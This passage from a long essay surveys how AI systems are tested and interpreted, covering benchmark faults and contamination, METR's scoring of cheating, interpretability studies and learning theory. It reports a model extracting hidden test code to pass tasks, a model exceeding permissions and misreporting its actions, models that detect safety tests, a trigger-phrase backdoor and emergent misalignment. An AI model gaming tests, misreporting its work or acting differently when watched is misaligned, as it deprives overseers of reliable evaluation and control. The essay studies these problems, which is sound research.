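SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to get the details of a test right. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem, such as a bug, along with the unfixed code, and has to write a solution. Tests that the model hasn't seen then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 older problems and removing the ones that seemed unfair. Developers soon adopted it as a standard measure of programming ability.

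By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the problems were responsible. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

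In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagramming tool recognise labels that give the type of data a variable holds. The tests relied on a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

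OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard for models, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems already make up about 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so the best models may have been close to the highest score they could fairly get.

Yet GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the setting had appeared in a later version of the same software. The answer had evidently been in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems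 or their official solutions, sometimes word for word, which suggests they had stored this material much as Block's machine stores its answers.

Nobody can tell from a score of 80.9% how much unfair tests lowered it and how much contamination raised it. OpenAI could separate the two effects only by reading individual problems and asking why models had passed or failed them. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

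### Deciding what counts as success

A tester also needs to decide what counts as solving a problem. In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) found that its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended almost entirely on this decision. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

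Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. It also submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

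| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

So the same model, in the same attempts at the same tasks, could do either a day and a half or nearly seven weeks of human work.

Such differences come from how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves out those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether the tester concludes that the model can do tasks of this length at least half the time therefore depends on her scoring rule.

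METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly. Someone worried about what a model could do if it ignored all the rules might reasonably count some cheating as success, since finding a flaw to exploit in a test environment takes skill. Another option is to exclude the cheating attempts, but this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

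METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. That was sensible, but it means METR relied partly on a general expectation about how fast models improve. METR also thinks that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a tester who worded them differently might have found a different amount of cheating.

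### Predicting results on new tasks

Behavioural tests may still predict some things. Part of the trouble is that developers usually report the average score on a benchmark, which doesn't help much with predicting performance on individual questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. You can't tell from that score alone whether the model will solve the easiest problem or the hardest one, and the score is a poor predictor of how it will do in other mathematics tests.

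Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to learn more from the same kind of test by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, including ones for logical reasoning, understanding other people's beliefs and several branches of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to a top category of 5 or above. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was out of the room might get a 4 for understanding beliefs but a 0 for working with quantities.

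They had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, which gave nearly 290,000 ratings, and checked that these agreed with people's ratings. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and recorded how each one's success changed as the demands rose. This produced an ability profile for each model, in the same units as the demands.

With only four scales, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model has more than enough of the third ability, but the question demands 4 of the second and the model has only 2, so we would expect it to fail. For it to succeed, either the model would have to improve at the second ability or somebody would have to change the question to demand less of it.

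The scales also separate kinds of difficulty that an average score mixes together. A question with ten simple additions is harder to get completely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. If a model gets each sum right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. One of the 18 scales therefore measures the volume of work in a question. Another measures how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one.

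Zhou and colleagues report that the profiles gave better predictions than statistical models working directly from the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. This is good evidence that testers can acquire the first of the four abilities, predicting untested cases, without examining a network's internals. They also gain some of the fourth, because they can expect a model to fail when a question requires more ability than its profile shows.

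It is more doubtful that a profile explains a failure. Molière mocked a doctor who said opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that a model failed a logic question because it is weak at logic sounds similar. Zhou and colleagues can say more than the doctor, because they measure the weakness on other questions and use it to predict new results. But a profile doesn't show how the model works inside, and a machine with stored answers could have the same profile as one that reasons.

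Zhou and colleagues developed the scales partly by trial and error, but they also took many of them from research on human and animal minds and had to decide in advance which differences between questions mattered. Durand and Lesley had made a similar choice for propellers, where picking the right quantity, V/nD, saved them hundreds of tests. The scales' success therefore supports behavioural testing, but it is better evidence for the weak thesis than for the claim that people can manage without theory. The study also used benchmark questions rather than long tasks in which a model acts for itself, so it is not yet known how well the method works for those.

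### Stopping a release

Developers can also act on test results without explaining them. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model because of internal tests. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The newspaper calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model over safety.

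Probably the best argument for testing from the outside is that a few bad failures can be enough to show that a model isn't safe enough for a billion uses, even though thousands of clean tests can't show that it is. OpenAI did not need to know the cause of the behaviour to decide against releasing the model.

OpenAI will need to know more about what caused the problem if it wants to fix it without trial and error. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, described a trade-off, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Whatever made it more persistent may also have made it more willing to carry on without permission. That is plausible, but testing it would require varying the training or looking inside the network. Outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was,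 because the press reports don't name the two evaluations or say how much worse the model did.

### The evaluation gap

Testing is most useful before a release, when problems are still relatively cheap to fix. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws this lesson from older industries, but adds that developers must keep monitoring their products after release because some failures will appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world.

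Some of the gap comes from benchmarks that don't measure what their names suggest. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by a shortcut that wouldn't help a user who asked the same thing in conversation. But a sound benchmark can also leave out what matters to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer or more empathetic. The warmer models made certain errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, but scored similarly on standard benchmarks.

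According to the report, this implies that some harms appear only after release, which may be too pessimistic. The researchers found these errors by testing the models, so the right test could have found them before release. But someone would have had to think of that test, and the standard benchmarks showed no sign of a problem.

In some cases the model itself adds to the gap, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave differently.

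Testers also can't anticipate everything that users will do. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers got around this training just by putting requests in the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. If a tester had made 3,000 harmful requests in the present tense and the model had refused them all, she could have correctly put its failure rate for such requests below 0.1%, but that estimate would not have covered requests in the past tense.

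## Experiments that look inside the network

Testing a network from the outside can show that it fails, but not why. Researchers with access to its internals can change any value it computes and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, consists largely of experiments like these. If researchers find the mechanism behind a behaviour, they may also learn where that behaviour will break down.

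One way to judge the methods is to try them on a machine that people already understand.

### Experiments on a microchip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and several other early computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording studied the simulation as if it were a brain while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

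Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and perhaps adds two stored numbers and saves the result. The circuit that adds is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would produce a description like this.

They began by removing transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred that remained mattered for some games but not others. A transistor in an adding circuit does the same simple job in every program, but one game may need that job while starting up when another doesn't. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results like the effects of brain injuries might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

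Observing the chip without damaging it was also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights. But the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. The chip's regions also had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. Another method looks for regions whose activity predicts what other regions will do next. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

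They did better when they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the signal are real parts of the design, but someone who had discovered only those would still not know that the chip carries out stored instructions.

Jonas and Kording admit that a chip is not a brain, and that starting up three games uses only part of what the chip can do. They also think that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that someone who already understood binary numbers might have looked for an adder. Their results therefore count mainly against collecting data without a hypothesis, which wasn't enough to understand the chip even with complete access and as much data as they wanted.

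### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose only task was to add numbers as people do on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

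The network quickly memorised the training pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed rather suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network was doing. It places each number on a circle, with neighbouring numbers 14/113 of a turn apart, or about 44.6°. After dropping the complete turns, 100 sits at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. These angles add up to 210.3°, which is where 37 sits. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine rather than as an angle, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

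cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 100 and 50, this gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864, which is the cosine of 210.3°. A similar formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the sum. A perfect match scores 1 and a number on the opposite side scores −1. One circle is not enough, because 45 is only 3.2° away from 37 on this circle and scores 0.998. So the network uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113 of a turn, and adds up the scores:

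| Step on the circle | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14/113 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35/113 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41/113 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42/113 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52/113 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The actual network gives some circles more weight than others, but it picks out the right answer in the same way.

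People can see patterns in almost anything, so Nanda and colleagues used ablations to check the ones they had found. The network did much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output. It did better when they removed everything except the five, with its loss falling by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with short formulas made of sines and cosines. This raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy.

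*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, a 2024 survey, points out that the same work also explains how the network learned. Nanda and colleagues measured how well versions of the network from earlier in training did with only the five frequencies. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes and kept developing for another 8,000, while the results on new pairs hardly improved. Those results jumped suddenly when training removed the memorised answers. Someone who tested only the network's answers would have seen little change for most of the time the method was developing.

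But Nanda and colleagues could track this progress only because they already knew what the finished network would do, and they could not predict when the jump would come. They also put a lot of manual work into one small network with a single task.

### One network, two explanations

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained similar networks on a clock with 59 hours, and some seemed to use a different method. They called adding angles the "Clock" method and the new one "Pizza".

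The Pizza method averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and the points halfway between the numbers in each pair all lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network can identify the sum from the line. This requires no multiplication, so the method suits the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found it, which lacked the component that can multiply.

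The method can't reliably add two numbers that sit opposite each other on the clock, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 12 and 6 add up to 6, while 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite cause the same problem. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, it answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, as the explanation predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle worked for some of the pairs that the others got wrong. A Clock network with three circles got everything right. Knowing the mechanism therefore let them say where the system would fail, which is the fourth ability, at least for the cut-down network.

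Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the networks that Zhong's group had trained and found that, in both kinds, the values entering the layer after the averaging step formed a filled disc, as the Pizza method would produce. Both kinds also responded more strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong's group had treated as a sign of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles but were wrong about how the network combines positions on them.

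McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers all the earlier ones. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when you divide it by 7 and 10 when you divide it by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, the first circle in the example above narrows the answer to a group that includes 29, 37 and 45, and the other circles rule out all but one. Their theory predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the number of hours, so a clock with 10,000 hours should need about twice as many as a clock with 100. When they trained networks on clocks of many sizes, the counts fitted this prediction well.

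Sceptics of interpretability can cite this dispute as strong evidence, because researchers had complete access to tiny networks that did one well-defined task and still disagreed about how the networks did it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' algorithm to other operations, such as rearranging lists, but McCracken and colleagues report that another group examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

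The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found the numbers arranged in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar trigonometry in a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images. Some of the rival accounts may also be true at once, just as a postal worker can be both sorting letters and reading postcodes. Where they do conflict, researchers can download the same network and check, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did. But researchers would probably take much longer to notice that a convincing explanation of a large language model was wrong.

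### How Claude adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Individual units in such a model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute that imitates parts of the model using 30 million "features". Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme, and only a few are active at a time. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to trace the influence of one feature on another.

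Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate features for saying "Austin", but there was also a shortcut that skipped Texas. When they switched off the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Correct answers alone, however many, could not have shown that the model was using an intermediate step.

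The researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn, which it had not used. It said that it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens.

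Claude has presumably read thousands of explanations of carrying but none of the method it uses itself. It learned to add and to explain addition separately, and nothing in its training forced its explanation to match its method. People also give wrong accounts of how they do things. Anthropic makes the same comparison, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. Developers therefore need to check a model's explanation of its own behaviour as they would any other evidence.

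If Claude uses the traced method and its rough estimate is too far off, the answer should be wrong by ten but still have the correct last digit. Someone who believed Claude's own explanation would instead expect errors from forgotten carries. These often produce the same wrong answers, so arithmetic tests alone might not distinguish the two methods.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they think they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the part it misses. They therefore treat each trace as a hypothesis and test it by changing the original model, as they did with Texas and California. These tests are good evidence for the cases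 they cover, but a developer who wants to understand a particular failure can't count on the method to explain it.

### Words that a model is ready to say

By July 2026, some of the same researchers had a simpler tool. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe the Jacobian lens, which turns the values in the middle of a network into a short list of words that those values make the model more likely to say, now or later. In symbols, the lens is

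J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

where h stands for the values in a middle layer and h(final) for the values in the last layer, from which the network works out the next word. The fraction is a slope. Suppose that raising a value in the middle by 0.01 raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.02 in one passage and has no effect in another. The slopes are 2 and 0, so the average is 1. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages because they want to find what a pattern generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it does in one context.

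When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the request or the answer. In other cases, it picked out a bug in some code or a suspicious search result before the model had written anything about it. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these patterns, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning.

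The lens can also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens while the model's answers gave no sign of suspicion. When they removed the patterns for those words, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways the ordinary test had not revealed.

They also used their account to predict something new. If a model reasons silently with the same patterns that it uses to speak, then training it to say certain things should change how it behaves even when it doesn't say them. To test this, they trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour in the original situations improved even without interruptions, although they hadn't trained it to behave better there, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When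 they removed these new patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for their account than a fit to behaviour already observed, because the prediction could have failed.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, though the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. Its results for roughly the first third of the network are mostly unreadable, and the researchers think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. The model may therefore be using an idea even when the lens doesn't show the word for it.

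The study's title comes from a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary by two neuroscientists, describes several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, during which the study changed partly in response to their questions. This outside criticism is useful, but it does not replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

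### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people or offering dangerous advice. Before publishing, they had shown other researchers a list of possible results, and most of those researchers found this one very surprising.

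Betley and colleagues learned a lot without looking inside the network. They repeated the training with the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. This model did not give the disturbing answers. So the flawed code alone wasn't the cause, and it seemed to matter that the assistant was deceiving someone. In another version of the training, the assistant wrote flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. That model seemed fine until somebody used the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would probably have found nothing wrong.

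In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke the model's internal activity into features, much as Lindsey's group had done, and compared the features before and after the extra training. One feature stood out because of how it changed, and in ordinary text it was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced disturbing answers, and weakening it in a retrained model improved the answers.

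Experiments that look inside the network suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from its training text. Extra training on deceptive code could teach it thousands of separate facts about when to add a flaw. But it is easier to make the model act more like a character who would write such code, and that character also gives nasty answers to other questions. This explains why a harmless reason for the request made such a difference.

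Their explanation came after Betley's surprising results, so fitting those results is only a weak test of it. The explanation did lead to some new predictions. The feature's activity helped distinguish the misaligned models from the others, and in some cases it rose when the training data contained too few bad examples for behavioural tests to detect a problem, which could give developers an early warning. Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely undo the damage, though a developer might have tried that without any theory. Their account gives no formula for working out how much bad data is too much or which narrow habits will spread.

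Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the Jacobian lens to a different model, one disposed to write malicious code. The lens's output included the words "secretly" and "trick".

### Patterns in random networks, and a broader doubt

A method for finding meaning in a network is useless if it finds meaning in every network. Thomas Heap and colleagues tested for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They applied a popular method for extracting features to language models whose weights were still random, so the models couldn't do anything useful. An automatic system rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. Some of the patterns presumably came from the text the researchers fed in, which has its own structure.

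So a feature with a sensible label is weak evidence about what a model has learned. Researchers can partly address this by also running every method on a random network, as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. They can also change the feature and see whether the output changes as predicted. A random network can't name the capital of Texas, so swapping its feature for Texas with one for California wouldn't make it output "Sacramento". Interventions like this are more convincing than labels, but they can mislead too. In Jonas and Kording's experiment, removing a transistor stopped Donkey Kong, but the obvious interpretation of that result was wrong.

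In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress it into an explanation a person can hold in mind. They also note that companies have invested in mechanistic interpretability for more than a decade, that several once-promising methods have disappointed, and that Google DeepMind had recently moved away from one of them. They would rather study large-scale patterns in a model's activity, from the top down, than trace individual parts.

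Lillicrap and Kording had similar doubts about compression, and Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter does little to dispel such doubts. But a developer doesn't always need to understand the whole model. A reliable way to tell whether it has recognised a safety test would be valuable even if the rest stayed obscure. The Jacobian lens is also closer than circuit tracing to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because it averages over many contexts and looks for patterns that the whole network uses. Their objection is stronger against anyone who hopes to prove that a model is safe by inspecting it. That would require finding every mechanism that matters, and a tool that explains some of them can't show that the others are harmless.

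### Testing or theory

These studies are tests because people changed something and observed the result. Unlike behavioural tests, the successful ones also needed a hypothesis about what was inside. Jonas and Kording had excellent data but tried to do without a hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues used their idea about circles to choose which frequencies to remove, and Gurnee and colleagues used theirs to design a new kind of training.

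Nanda and colleagues developed a theory of one network. Anyone can use five frequencies and a little trigonometry to derive how it will score any pair of numbers before running it. But they can't derive which frequencies the next network will learn, or whether a network trained on another task will use circles at all. McCracken and colleagues' rule about logarithms covers many networks, though only for one kind of arithmetic. Learning mechanics, the proposed mathematical theory of training, is meant to provide principles that apply much more widely. For Claude, researchers have explained a growing number of cases and made some predictions that worked. They don't have a theory, but they know more than they could learn from a record of inputs and outputs.

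This supports the weak thesis. If "building and seeing" includes looking inside the network, people can acquire all four abilities for a small network, but they do so by developing a theory of that network.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would correctly explain its decisions in a way people could understand. Most respondents thought this unlikely, and only about 20% gave it better than even odds. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results as of October 2025, according to its *FAQ*.

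The respondents answered before any of the work on Claude appeared, so they might be more optimistic now. But they were asked what users will be able to learn from the system itself. To find out how Claude adds 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues needed its weights, a substitute model with 30 million features and a series of experiments. A user who asked Claude would have been told that it carried the one, which is not the method the experiments found.

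## What mathematical theory has added

Researchers who look inside a network usually end up with an explanation of that one network. Mathematicians have wanted general principles that would let developers know what to expect before they train anything. Theory, like experiment, should help people predict, change and explain what networks do, and identify where they will fail. By that standard, the best-established theory of learning did badly when large networks arrived.

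### Why large networks ought to have failed

A network is useful only if it generalises, which means doing well on examples it has not seen. Statisticians worked out long ago when success on old examples justifies trust on new ones. Suppose a developer checks M candidate rules on n examples and picks the best. She can be 95% confident that its error rate on new examples will exceed its error rate on the old ones by no more than

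√((ln M + 3)/(2n))

With 1,000 candidates and 50,000 examples, the allowance is about one percentage point. It grows with M, the number of candidates, because one of many may fit the examples by luck, just as one of several thousand people guessing ten coin tosses will probably get them all right.

If the candidates are all the possible versions of a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2^(32 × 1.65 million) of them. Then ln M is about 37 million, and the formula allows a gap of about 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, this guarantees nothing. Theorists also had subtler measures, based on how flexible a network was instead of how many versions it had, and standard precautions against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples. Many expected either the measures or the precautions to explain why large networks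 worked.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put these explanations to a simple test. (Recht, who later called batch normalisation a mystery, was one of the group.) They took 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one, so that a frog might become a truck. This left nothing to learn. They then trained a network of the size just described, without changing its settings:

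| Labels | Correct on training photographs | Correct on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network memorised all 50,000 random labels in only a little more time than it took to learn the true ones. It then did no better than chance on new photographs. Networks could also memorise labels for images made of random noise. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels on a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

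Rademacher complexity, one of the subtler measures, is how well a type of network can match labels chosen by tossing a coin. A score of 1 means a perfect match and makes the guarantee worthless. The experiment suggests that ordinary networks score about 1. It also rules out any explanation based only on the architecture, the number of weights and the learning rule, because these were the same in both rows of the table. Precautions against overfitting do not provide the explanation either. The network in the first row had none, and adding two of the usual ones raised its test accuracy only to about 89%.

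The statisticians' formula sets only an upper limit, so it was still correct even though the true gap was far below it. But people had drawn a stronger conclusion from this kind of reasoning. One standard textbook said that a model with no errors on its training data would typically generalise poorly, and a developer who believed that would have made her networks too small. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (August 2026) still treated the random-label result as a puzzle to be solved.

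### Double descent

Textbooks taught that as a model grows, its error on new examples first falls and then rises. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the error can fall again if the model keeps growing, a pattern they called double descent. They trained simple networks on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of features, the quantities that a network computes from an image and combines into an answer. The error first fell and then rose, as expected. At 10,000 features, the network could only just fit every training image, and its predictions on new images were useless. With still more features, the error fell again, ending below the best result for a small network.

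The peak occurs because a network that can only just fit its training data has to use whatever features it has, however unsuitable. Suppose a network still has an error of 1 on one training example, and the only feature left to correct the error has a value of 0.01 there. The network needs a weight of 100 on that feature. If the feature has a value of 1 in a new example, the prediction will be off by 100.

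A network with more features than it needs to fit its data can use smaller weights. The one-weight network with input 2 and correct answer 6 needed a weight of 3, whose square is 9. If the network received the same input twice, it could use two weights of 1.5, whose squares add up to 4.5. With k copies of the input, the squares can add up to 9/k. Many combinations of weights would fit the example, but for simple models the usual learning rule, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Smaller weights generally give smoother predictions, which suit most real data. Belkin and colleagues proposed this as the reason for the second descent.

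Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the whole curve for linear regression, where the prediction is just a weighted sum of the features. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of examples. In their simplest case, random noise in the training answers adds an error of γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and 1/(γ − 1) when it is above 1, in multiples of the noise's variance. With 1,000 examples this gives:

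| Features | γ | Error due to noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 1,100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 11,000 | 11 | 0.1 |

The formula implies that more data can make a model worse. If a developer has 1,000 features and increases the number of examples from 500 to 900, γ falls from 2 to 1.11 and the error due to noise rises from 1 to 9. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found the same effect in modern deep networks, and also found that a single network's error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

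Noise is only one source of error, though. In the simplest case, another source grows as features are added, and the best model overall is a small one. The largest models do best instead when every feature carries some information about a few underlying causes. This may well be true of photographs, because thousands of pixels depend on a few objects. The mathematics therefore gives a condition under which larger models are better, which a curve drawn through test results could not provide.

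Experimenters saw double descent shortly before theorists explained it. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), Vallet and colleagues demonstrated it with artificial data in 1989, and Opper and colleagues proved a first result about it in 1990. Most people in machine learning overlooked this work, so the experiments of 2018 came as a surprise and theorists had to explain double descent again.

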